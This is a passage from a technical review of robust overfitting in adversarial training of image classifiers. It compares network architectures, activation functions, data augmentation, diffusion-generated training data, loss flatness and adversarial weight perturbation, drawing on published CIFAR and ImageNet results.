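The reshaped network had a lower best error in every case, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. The rise in error shrank with TRADES and MART but not with PGD training, and under 20-step PGD the PGD-trained network's rise grew from 3.2 to 4.3 points. Reshaping therefore improves the network without reliably preventing robust overfitting. Although the two networks have nearly the same number of weights, the reshaped one needs twice as many operations per image because more of its weights act on larger images.

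A different Huang led a larger search. Huang, Lu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), trained more than 1,200 networks. They also found that the last stage should be smaller than the first two, and that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones for the same amount of computation. Their rule has two parts:

- Divide the blocks between the stages in the ratio 2:2:1 and the widths in the ratio 2:2.5:1.
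- Choose the total depth and total width so that depth makes up 70% of their sum.

Their smallest design has 14, 14 and 7 blocks in its three stages, with widths of 5, 7 and 3. Its 35 blocks make up 70% of the sum of block count and total width (35/50). In a standard 28-layer Wide ResNet of width 10, which has four blocks per stage, the share is 29% (12/42).

Huang, Lu and colleagues combined this scaling rule with a redesigned residual block to make RobustResNet. With TRADES training on CIFAR-10, the smallest RobustResNet had an AutoAttack error of 45.6%, against 48.3% for a 28-layer Wide ResNet with about twice as many weights. The largest had 43.7%, against 47.2% for a 70-layer Wide ResNet with 267 million weights. They reported a gain of about 3 points from the block alone and about 2.5 from the scaling rule alone, but only a little over 3.5 from the two together. They give one error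 per network, so their results do not show whether RobustResNets overfit less.

### Activation functions

An activation function is the nonlinear function that a network applies to each output of a layer. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a kink at zero. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue that the activation function's curvature matters, and define curvature as the largest second derivative. The curvature is 0.5 for SiLU (x·sigmoid(x)), about 0.8 for GeLU and 2 for LiSHT (x·tanh(x)).

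For a two-layer network f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x) with activation function σ, the second derivatives of the output with respect to the input are

$$\nabla_x^2 f(x)=W_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A larger σ″ allows the whole network to curve more sharply. Suppose an image's score is a distance c from the decision boundary, the gradient there is g, and ν is the largest curvature in any direction. If a quadratic approximation holds near the image, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label is at least

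$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, this is 0.83 for ν = 0.5 and 0.46 for ν = 5. A sharply curving score can reach the boundary sooner than its gradient suggests. Singla and colleagues offer this argument as intuition, not proof, and it concerns robustness at a given moment rather than the loss of robustness during training.

In the experiments, ResNet-18 networks were trained for 200 epochs, 10% of the training images were held out for early stopping, and robust error was measured under 20-step PGD.

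| Dataset | Activation | Final robust training error | Early-stopped robust error | Final robust error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiSHT | 7.7% | 49.7% | 52.8% | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 17.5% | 48.9% | 50.8% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | GeLU | 34.6% | 49.9% | 50.7% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 43.9% | 50.6% | 51.1% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiSHT | 6.4% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 20.1% | 74.1% | 81.2% | 7.1 |
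| CIFAR-100 | GeLU | 42.0% | 73.7% | 78.4% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 62.2% | 74.2% | 75.7% | 1.5 |

SiLU nearly removed the rise on both datasets. On CIFAR-100 this made the final network 5.5 points better than with ReLU, but the early-stopped networks performed equally well. On CIFAR-10 SiLU was worse than ReLU at both checkpoints. Like excessive weight decay, SiLU mainly stopped the network from fitting its training set.

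A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Singla and colleagues varied the curvature within one family of functions, x·sigmoid(sx), whose curvature is s/2. As s rose from 0.5 to 10, the final robust error fell from 53.0% to 10.8% on training images and from 54.8% to 49.4% on test images. The network with the largest gap between training and test error was the most robust on test images. Singla and colleagues treat reducing that gap as the goal, but a small gap is not useful if both errors are high.

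Smoothness itself does not seem to matter, because the same pattern appears with LeakyReLU, which has a kink like ReLU but outputs a fraction of each negative input instead of zero.

These results conflict with those of Stutz and colleagues, whose SiLU network fitted its training set closely and still overfitted badly. The activation function alone therefore does not determine how much a network overfits. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that smooth activations work well only if weight decay is not applied to the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation. That might explain part of the conflict, but this is a guess.

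Any benefit from smooth activations also seems to shrink in larger networks. Pang and colleagues replaced ReLU with Softplus, a smooth version of it, and compared best checkpoints under 10-step PGD. Robust error fell from 46.4% to 45.7% on a ResNet-18, but rose from 43.4% to 43.6% on a Wide ResNet of width 10, where AutoAttack error still fell by 0.5 points. All these differences are close to the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set. In a width sweep by Singla and colleagues, a SiLU network of width 4 matched a ReLU network of width 15 at the end of training, and the SiLU curve had no double descent, but the two activations gave equal errors at large widths.

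The effect of smooth activation functions also depends on the training recipe. Huang, Lu and colleagues kept ReLU in their block because smooth functions rarely beat it under their baseline recipe, although SiLU did better under a more advanced one. Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, found a clear benefit from smooth functions on ImageNet. With single-step training, switching a ResNet-50 from ReLU to SiLU cut its error under 10-step PGD at 4/255 from 69.4% to 65.9%.

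### Normalisation and other parts of the block

Batch normalisation can run in two modes while the attack generates training examples. Training mode uses the mean and variance of the current batch and updates the stored averages at every attack step. Evaluation mode uses the stored averages without updating them. Pang and colleagues compared the modes on six architectures and found that evaluation mode lowered clean error by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed robust error by at most 0.6 points in either direction. They recommend evaluation mode because it keeps partially optimised adversarial examples out of the stored averages.

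Huang, Lu and colleagues also considered group normalisation, which normalises groups of channels within one image, and instance normalisation, which normalises each channel separately. They kept batch normalisation in their final design.

The evidence on whether squeeze-and-excitation improves robustness is contradictory. The module uses a small network to compute one number per channel from the whole image, then multiplies the channel by that number. A larger reduction ratio r makes this network narrower. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the standard module with r = 16 raised robust error by 0.6 points on a large network, and that it helped only after they added a skip connection around it. Peng and colleagues found that the standard module lowered a smaller network's AutoAttack error by 0.5 points at r = 16 and 0.8 at r = 2, but raised it by 0.9 at r = 64. The differences are small,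 and the two groups used different blocks and network sizes.

In one test relevant to sparsity, Rice and colleagues' ℓ1 penalty made the best checkpoint worse. Some adversarial training recipes for transformers randomly drop parts of the attention computation, which is similar to dropout, where random units are switched off during training. These recipes also make several other changes, so the separate effect of this random dropping is unclear.

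### Why leaderboards cannot compare architecture with early stopping

Huang, Lu and colleagues open their paper with a chart of progress on CIFAR-10 without additional data. Each point is labelled with one idea, and the errors are measured under AutoAttack.

| Idea | Network | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 34 layers, width 10 | 46.9% |
| Early stopping | 34 layers, width 20 | 46.6% |
| Data augmentation | 70 layers, width 16 | 39.9% |
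| Architecture (RobustResNet) | 147 million weights | 38.9% |

The chart does not show how much early stopping helps. The early-stopped network is 0.3 points ahead of the TRADES network, but the TRADES network had also stopped early, and the early-stopped network was twice as wide and had more weight decay. It is more than 9 points ahead of an earlier point on the chart, PGD training by Mądry and colleagues at 56.0%. That gap is not a better estimate, because Pang and colleagues note that Rice and colleagues' version of PGD training was much more robust than the original even without early stopping.

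The RobustResNet result builds on the data augmentation recipe in the row above it, so the architecture accounts for only the last 1.0 point of the gain over early stopping.

The table of standard and reshaped networks allows a fairer comparison, because the networks in each pair share a training method. Starting from the final checkpoint of the standard network, the gains in AutoAttack error were:

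| Training method | Reshaping only | Early stopping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.7 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| TRADES | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| MART | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

Early stopping helped more than reshaping the network each time, and combining them gave nearly the sum of their separate gains. But with 500,000 extra images, reshaping gained 0.6 points and early stopping 0.1.

Peng and colleagues found that the benefit of an architecture depends heavily on how the network is trained. They changed the depth, width, first layers and activation of a 28-layer Wide ResNet and added squeeze-and-excitation. This cut AutoAttack error by 3.5 percentage points with PGD training, 0.3 with TRADES and 0.5 with MART. On a 70-layer network, the reduction was 1.9 points with PGD training but only 0.4 with 50 million generated images.

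### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another through attention, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Comparisons between the two types depend heavily on how the models are trained. Peng and colleagues trained both on ImageNet with the same single-step method and attacked them with 10-step PGD at 4/255. Swin-T, a transformer with 28 million weights, had a robust error of 81.5%, compared with 69.6% for a ResNet-50 with 26 million. They attributed the difference to the optimiser, learning rate and data augmentation, since transformers usually need AdamW, very small learning rates and heavy augmentation.

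Transformers came much closer to convolutional networks when trained with recipes designed for them. XCiT, a family of transformers, had AutoAttack errors of 58.2% with 26 million weights and 52.4% with 104 million, compared with 55.9% and 51.1% for Peng and colleagues' convolutional networks of the same sizes. The XCiT figures come from another group's training runs, because the recipes for the two types of network are incompatible, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence about the architecture.

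The gap looks wider on CIFAR-10, but much of it comes from extra training data. Peng and colleagues list a robust error of 42.4% for their best transformer and 34.3% for a modified Wide ResNet trained with a million generated images. The unmodified Wide ResNet had an error of 37.2% with those images, compared with 50.7% in ordinary PGD training.

Transformers also overfit. The ViT-B in the Muon experiments lost robustness after its best checkpoint with both SGD and Muon, so switching to a transformer did not remove the need for early stopping.

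## Data augmentation and extra data

In the comparison of standard and reshaped networks, early stopping added almost no robustness once training included 500,000 extra images. A network loses robustness late in training when it can fit its adversarial training images too closely, and a larger or more varied training set makes that harder. How much early stopping helps therefore depends largely on the training data.

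### Pseudo-labelled images

Photographs are easy to collect but expensive to label. Robust classification seems to need more training data than ordinary classification, so an ordinary classifier may learn enough from a small labelled set to label further images for robust training. The procedure, pseudo-labelling, goes like this:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, without attacks, on the labelled images.
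2. Run it on a large set of unlabelled images and take its predicted class as each image's label.
3. Keep the images that it scores highest in each class.
4. Fill each training batch partly with original images and partly with pseudo-labelled ones.
5. Attack the whole batch and update the weights as usual.

Rice and colleagues took their 500,000 pseudo-labelled images from Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 also comes from. Their network's robust error varied by almost 10 points between epochs instead of rising steadily. Over the last five epochs, the error averaged 6.9 points above that of the best checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the last network's error could differ by several points depending on when training stopped.

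These swings differ from robust overfitting. Clean error accounted for 5.8 of the 6.9 points and boundary error for 1.1, whereas in the ordinary CIFAR-10 run the whole increase came from boundary error.

The swings may also be specific to this set-up. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, trained a Wide ResNet with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, and robust overfitting disappeared. Stutz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with extra images, and its final and early-stopped checkpoints had the same error.

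### Why cutout and mixup did little

Data augmentation changes the training images at random, so the network seldom sees the same image twice. Nearly all CIFAR-10 training includes some augmentation, usually padding each image by 4 pixels on every side, cropping it back to 32 by 32 at a random position and flipping half of the images. Rebuffi and colleagues' early-stopped Wide ResNet had a robust error of 57.7% without any augmentation and 46.3% with padding and cropping, under AutoAttack combined with the MultiTargeted attack. The 46.3% figure is the baseline for judging cutout and mixup.

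Rice and colleagues varied the side length of the cutout patch from 2 to 20 pixels, and mixup's α, which controls how evenly it blends two images, from 0.2 to 2.0. Weak settings did not prevent robust overfitting, and strong ones stopped the network from fitting the training data. The network overfitted at every patch size, though less with larger patches. Mixup reduced overfitting more than cutout did, but its error curve was noisy. Both methods reduced the rise in error after the minimum but did not lower the minimum, which early stopping already finds.

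Rebuffi and colleagues found that weight averaging helps more when robust error stays flatter during training. The running average then combines networks that are equally good but make different mistakes, whereas overfitting adds ever worse networks to it. Three snapshots from one run had nearly the same robust error, but of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right.

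They tested this with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. Without weight averaging, an early-stopped CutMix network had about 47.5% robust error, 1.1 points worse than with padding and cropping. Weight averaging lowered the error by 5.0 points with CutMix but only 0.8 with padding and cropping. The next table compares the two augmentations, both with weight averaging and early stopping.

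| Network | Robust error, pad and crop | Robust error, CutMix | Clean error, pad and crop | Clean error, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.5% | 47.7% | 16.9% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 47.5% | 45.2% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Wide ResNet (28 layers, width 10) | 45.6% | 42.5% | 15.7% | 13.9% |
| Wide ResNet (34 layers, width 20) | 44.3% | 40.8% | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| Wide ResNet (70 layers, width 16) | 42.8% | 39.9% | 14.0% | 12.8% |

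CutMix made every network more robust. It raised clean error on the two small networks and lowered it on the large ones, probably because small networks fit the harder images less well than large ones do.

Mixup gained only 0.9 points on the 28-layer network, and worked best at α = 0.2, where most blends stay close to one of the original images. Cutout and CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which cover about 39% of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues hypothesise that blending destroys fine local detail, while a patch leaves the detail on either side of its edge intact. This fits their finding that inverting colours or reducing the number of brightness levels also harmed robustness.

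CutMix added about 2 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with the same network, but only 0.5 on SVHN. SVHN's photographs of house numbers often contain several digits, so pasting in part of another photograph does not suit them.

### Stronger augmentation alone

Augmentation can also beat early stopping without weight averaging. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, separated two properties of an augmentation, hardness and diversity. They define hardness using a network M that has had adversarial training without augmentation:

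$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the augmented test images}}$$

If a model M classifies 50% of the test images correctly under attack, but 40% once the images are augmented, the hardness is 1.25. As hardness increased, robust overfitting kept shrinking, but the final network's clean and robust errors went through up to three phases. With some transformations, both errors fell at first. Then clean error rose while robust error kept falling. Finally both rose, because the network could no longer fit the images.

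Diversity had no such limit in their experiments. Using more types of transformation, or more places to apply them, usually lowered both clean and robust error. Varying the strength of a transformation lowered clean error for almost all transformations, but robust error for only some.

Cropshift is a more diverse crop designed to replace padding and cropping. At strength 8, it might remove 3 columns from the left, 1 from the right, and 2 rows each from the top and bottom. It then places the remaining 28 by 28 image at a random position in a black 32 by 32 frame. The hardness of padding and cropping is more difficult to control because it can remove anywhere from zero to four rows and zero to four columns.

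The full scheme, IDBH (improved diversity and balanced hardness), applies a flip, Cropshift, one colour or shape change and random erasing in turn, each with its own probability. Li and Spratling tuned all the strengths together. The table gives average AutoAttack errors over three runs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight averaging.

| Augmentation | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Rise | Final clean error |
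|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad and crop | 51.8% | 57.5% | 5.7 | 16.0% |
| Cutout | 50.8% | 52.3% | 1.4 | 15.9% |
| CutMix | 50.3% | 51.9% | 1.6 | 18.5% |
| AutoAugment | 50.9% | 51.3% | 0.4 | 16.0% |
| IDBH, weak | 49.7% | 51.1% | 1.4 | 14.2% |
| IDBH, strong | 49.3% | 50.0% | 0.8 | 15.1% |

At the end of training, strong IDBH was 1.8 points better than early-stopped training with padding and cropping. This contradicts Rice and colleagues' conclusion that no remedy alone improves significantly on early stopping, although they did not test augmentations of this kind. AutoAugment's final error was only 0.5 points below the early-stopped baseline, close to the 0.6 points that Stutz and colleagues found.

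Early stopping still helped when training larger networks with IDBH. On a 34-layer Wide ResNet of width 10, error rose from 44.2% at the best checkpoint to 46.0% at the last, so early stopping gained 1.8 points. Adding adversarial weight perturbation cut the best error to 42.1% and the rise to 0.2 points. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) removed the rise on a ResNet-18 by combining IDBH with a different loss and learning-rate schedule, which gave an AutoAttack error of 48.5% at both checkpoints.

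The best augmentation hardness depends on the network. Li and Spratling found that the best cutout patch was 8 pixels wide for a narrow network and 20 pixels wide for the ResNet-18. *AROID* (2023) avoids fixing the hardness in advance by training a second model to choose the augmentation for each image.

Augmentation can also make early stopping select a worse checkpoint. Li and Spratling found that AutoAugment made PGD underestimate the error. On their narrow network, the checkpoint that looked best under 10-step PGD had an AutoAttack error of 57.4%, compared with 56.7% for the final checkpoint. Using a strong attack on the validation set matters more when augmentation is heavy.

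Augmentation may help more when some classes have few images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training Under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) found that augmentation alone reduced robust overfitting and improved robustness on such data, and attributed the gain to greater diversity.

### Millions of generated images

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise from images. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, it produces a new image. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model that had learned only from CIFAR-10's own training images. Their method for making a million images has four steps:

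1. Ask the model for 5 million images, specifying a class for each.
2. Score every image with an ordinary classifier.
3. Keep the top 20% in each class, labelled with the class requested.
4. Train with TRADES on batches that are 30% original and 70% generated images.

For larger sets, Wang and colleagues kept every generated image. An epoch always had 50,000 images, so adding generated data did not lengthen training. They chose the best epoch using 40-step PGD on a validation set. The next table shows AutoAttack errors for a 28-layer Wide ResNet of width 10 trained for 400 epochs.

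| Generated images | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Gain from early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 45.6% | 54.7% | 9.1 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 44.3% | 51.2% | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 41.2% | 46.6% | 5.4 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 40.1% | 40.9% | 0.8 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 37.2% | 37.2% | 0.0 |
| 1 million | 394 | 36.7% | 36.5% | −0.2 |
| 50 million | 395 | 35.5% | 35.5% | 0.0 |

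The gain from early stopping fell steadily as the data grew and vanished at around 500,000 images, ten times the size of the original training set. Doubling the training set was not nearly enough to remove the gain. The extra images also lowered the best error by 10 points, which early stopping cannot do.

How often each image is repeated helps to explain the pattern. Over 400 epochs, the network trains on 14 million generated images, counting repeats. Each one appears 280 times if there are 50,000 of them, but only 14 times if there are a million. Each original image appears about 120 times, instead of 400 without generated data. With 50 million generated images, 400 epochs use less than a third of them, which is probably one reason why the error hardly improved beyond 5 million. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the network was too small to benefit fully.

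Without the extra images, lengthening training from 400 to 800 epochs raised the best checkpoint's error from 45.4% to 46.9%. But with 20 million generated images, lengthening training from 400 to 2,400 epochs lowered that error from 36.3% to 32.7%, and the final checkpoint was never more than 0.1 points worse than the best. Wang and colleagues still use early stopping by default because it does not reduce robustness.

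Augmentation and generated data seem to have the same effect. With a million generated images, the usual padding, cropping and flipping gave an error of 36.7%. Cutout, CutMix, AutoAugment, RandAugment and IDBH gave errors between 36.7% and 37.2%, so none of them reduced it.

The quality of the generated images matters too. The error was 42.2% when the diffusion model took 5 denoising steps and 36.7% when it took 20. The 5-step images were further from the real ones by a standard statistical measure. The generator's training data can matter even more. On Tiny ImageNet, a million images from a generator trained only on that dataset lowered the error from 78.4% to 76.6%. A generator trained on the much larger ImageNet lowered it to 68.7%.

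### How low the error can go

Wang and colleagues trained a 70-layer Wide ResNet of width 16 using 50 million generated images. On CIFAR-10, it reached a robust error of 29.3% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with 6.8% clean error. The same method gave a robust error of 57.3% on CIFAR-100, and 15.1% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. In 2023 these results beat every entry on RobustBench for the same budgets, including networks trained on external photographs.

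*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated how much further this approach can go by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from the resources used in training and the quality of the generated images. The fitted laws predict that the CIFAR-10 error will level off near 10%, however much data and computation developers use. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then in use.

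In a small study in the same paper, people also misclassified about 10% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed those images so much that the original label no longer fitted. A model could therefore reach 0% error at this budget only by predicting some wrong labels.

More recent work uses diffusion models for purposes other than generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model. This consistently improved adversarial training across the settings and datasets tested, which suggests that training on generated images does not capture everything useful that the diffusion model has learned.

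### Too few images

With very little data, adversarial training can be worse than ordinary training, and early stopping does not always prevent this. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) uses Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds cut from photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds. The classifier must tell the two apart. The attacker may brighten or darken the whole bird by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but cannot change the background.

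A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was trained on 20 Waterbirds images. Early stopping on held-out data narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary training, but adversarial training still had a higher average robust error, at 33.5% against 29.1%.

Robust error is at most the clean error plus the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. With 20 images, adversarial training reduced the second part slightly and increased the first much more. Clarysse and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simple linear model. The first coordinate of each input is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, all other coordinates are random noise, and the attacker can change only the first. When there are fewer training examples than noise coordinates, the robust error of the classifier with the widest margin is

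$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}}{\varphi}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ε_tr is the budget used in training and φ is a positive number that does not depend on ε_tr. The error therefore rises as the training budget grows. Take r = 12, a test budget of 4, 1,000 coordinates, 50 examples and noise with standard deviation 1, which makes φ about 2.2. Ordinary training then gives an error of about 0.4%, and training at a budget of 4 gives about 19%. The attack moves the two classes closer together in the only informative coordinate, so the classifier relies more on noise that happens to separate the 50 examples.

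On both Waterbirds and CIFAR-10, adversarial training hurt when there were few training images but helped when there were more. On Waterbirds, it began to help at about 200 images. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, with an attack that blacks out a 2 by 2 square, it raised the robust error of four networks by 2 to 8 points.

Clarysse and colleagues limit their claim to attacks that remove information about the class, such as shadows, blur and masks. They accept that adversarial training works well against small ℓ∞ perturbations, so the Waterbirds result is weak evidence about early stopping under the perturbation budgets used for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

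## Flatness of the robust loss, weight perturbation and weight averaging

Some methods leave the training data unchanged and aim for weights where the robust loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Researchers call such solutions flat, and call a solution sharp if a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. One explanation of robust overfitting is that long training moves the network from a flat solution to a sharp one.

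### Why flat solutions might generalise

The test loss and the training loss are different functions of the weights, so the weights that minimise one are slightly off for the other. Suppose a single weight w has training loss aw²/2, where a is the curvature, and the test loss has the same shape but its minimum is 0.1 away. At the training minimum, the test loss is then 0.005a above its lowest value, which is 0.01 for a flat solution with a = 2 and 1.0 for a sharp one with a = 200.

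The argument assumes that the two minima are equally far apart in both cases. This is not guaranteed, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Measuring flatness

Stutz and colleagues perturb the weights w by a random ν and measure how much the robust loss rises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_{w+\nu}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_{w}(x+\delta),y\big)$$

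The first term is the robust loss of the perturbed network and the second is the robust loss of the original. Averaging the difference over test images and ten random weight perturbations ν gives the average-case flatness. Worst-case flatness replaces the average over ν with a maximum, and PGD searches for the most harmful ν and δ jointly. On both measures, a lower value means a flatter loss.

The perturbation may be at most a fraction ξ of each layer's own size:

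$$\|\nu^{(l)}\|_2\le\xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2\quad\text{for every layer } l$$

Stutz and colleagues set ξ to 0.5 for random weight perturbations but only 0.00075 for worst-case ones, because the loss rises very quickly in the most harmful direction.

Limiting the weight perturbation to the same size in every layer would make the measured flatness depend on the arbitrary scale of each layer's weights. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output. If both layers had a norm of 10, a perturbation of norm 1 would change each by 10%. After the rescaling, the norms are 100 and 1, and the same perturbation changes the first layer by 1% and the second by 100%.

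To check this, Stutz and colleagues doubled the weights of all convolutional layers in a trained ResNet-18, a change that batch normalisation cancels. Average-case flatness changed only from 1.21 to 1.27, and worst-case flatness from 6.48 to 6.49. But the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives and a common measure of sharpness, fell from 1,990 to 505.

The flatness measure also has to use the robust loss, with new adversarial examples generated for each perturbed network. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, attribute the failure of two earlier studies to reusing adversarial examples made for the unperturbed network, which underestimates the loss. Flatness of the clean loss is a poor substitute, since its correlation with the robust loss was only 0.27 across Stutz and colleagues' networks.

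### Flatness during training

Wu, Xia and Wang trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and plotted its robust loss along random directions in weight space. The best checkpoint came at epoch 103, just after the first drop in the learning rate. Until then the plots were flat and the gap between training and test robustness was small. Afterwards the plots became steadily sharper as the gap grew. They found the same pattern on two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, with an ℓ2 perturbation budget and with smoother learning-rate schedules.

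Stutz and colleagues likewise found that both kinds of flatness worsened as soon as the robust test loss began to rise. In every run where early stopping lowered the robust loss, it also gave a flatter network.

But the flattest network is not always the most robust. When Wu, Xia and Wang compared early-stopped PGD training with TRADES, MART and training on extra images, the early-stopped network had the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test error, but not the lowest test error. Its robust training error was still about 40%. They conclude that flatness helps only if the network also fits its training data well.

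### Flatness across training methods

Stutz and colleagues also measured flatness at the end of training for their 19 methods. These are some of the results:

| Method | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Label noise | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 0.49 | 0.69 |
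| Weight decay | 0.50 | 3.93 |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| PGD training (baseline) | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| GeLU activation | 1.55 | 4.12 |
| MiSH activation | 1.56 | 3.54 |
| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 4.20 |

Across all the networks they trained, the robust test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. Part of that difference may be noise, since simply retraining the baseline changed its worst-case flatness from 6.49 to 5.1.

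The relationship also held within most methods. The strength of weight decay, TRADES or weight perturbation that gave the lowest robust loss tended to give a flatter network. Early-stopped networks from RobustBench, most of them Wide ResNets, were flatter and more robust than Stutz and colleagues' own networks.

### Does flatness cause robustness?

Flatness could instead be a by-product of not fitting the training set. Average-case flatness is between 0.28 and 0.50 for the nine methods with a final robust training error of 30% or more, and between 0.57 and 1.71 for the ten with a final error below 21%. A network that fits its attacked training images closely usually does so with large, confident scores, so its loss rises a lot when a change in the weights makes a confident prediction wrong.

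Early stopping separates the two explanations to some extent. Across the 19 methods, the average-case flatness of the final network correlates at 0.66 with the final robust error, but at −0.02 with the error after early stopping. Flatness at the end of training therefore seems to reflect how much a method has overfitted, but hardly how robust its best checkpoint was. The early-stopped networks' own flatness might be a better guide. Entropy-SGD is the clearest example. It has the flattest average-case loss in the table, but its early-stopped network was 2.3 points worse than the baseline's.

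Stutz and colleagues write that the smooth activations SiLU, MiSH and GeLU seem to improve flatness without a clear advantage in robustness. In their results, only worst-case flatness improves, while average-case flatness is worse than the baseline's. A change can therefore make a network flatter by one measure and less flat by the other.

Label smoothing improves both measures, but its final robust error was only 1.6 points below the baseline's. It reduces the training target for the correct class from 100% to 1 − s and divides s equally among the other classes. This stops the network from becoming very confident and so lowers the robust loss. But much of that reduction comes from images whose loss stays above 2.3, which the network still misclassifies.

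On average, label noise gives the same target as label smoothing. If 40% of the images get random labels, each image has a 64% chance of keeping its correct label, which matches smoothing with s = 0.36. Yet label noise cut the final error by 6.6 points and, unlike smoothing, kept the network from fitting its training set.

In ordinary training, flat minima do not always generalise. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) gives a simple counterexample. The curvature of the logistic loss vanishes as the scores grow, so a network that fits every training label with enormous scores sits at an extremely flat minimum, even if many of the labels are wrong. Gradient descent did not reach such solutions in the paper's experiments, and flatness did imply generalisation in parts of the input range under mild assumptions. The counterexample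 may not carry over to Stutz and colleagues' measures, because their perturbations grow with the weights.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points to experiments in which flatter networks generalised worse, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that sharpness reflects how complex the learned function is, so flatter is not always better. A review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), calls the relationship between flatness and generalisation subtle and favours local entropy, which depends on how many other low-loss solutions surround a given one. Entropy-SGD is built around local entropy, so its poor early-stopped result suggests that this quantity does not fully explain generalisation in adversarial training.

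### Adversarial weight perturbation

A more direct test is to make the loss flatter on purpose. Wu, Xia and Wang's method, adversarial weight perturbation, trains the network to have a low robust loss at the worst weights nearby:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|v^{(l)}\|\le\gamma\|w^{(l)}\|}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

The attacker chooses a separate δ for each image, but one v has to serve the whole batch. Each training step goes as follows:

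1. Attack the batch with 10-step PGD at the current weights w.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and take one step up it to get v, with a size of γ times the norm of each layer.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + v, on the same adversarial examples.
4. Go back to w and apply the update with the gradient from step 3.

For a layer with norm 10 and γ = 0.005, v has a norm of 0.05. The method adds one gradient computation to the eleven that 10-step adversarial training already needs, and Wu, Xia and Wang measured about 8% more training time. Taking more steps to compute v, or alternating more times between updating v and the images, brought little improvement.

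They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with γ = 0.01 and measured robust error under 20-step PGD. The best checkpoint is the one with the lowest test error, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Budget | PGD training, best | PGD training, final | Weight perturbation, best | Weight perturbation, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 46.6% | 55.5% | 40.9% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.2% | 55.6% | 44.6% | 45.3% |
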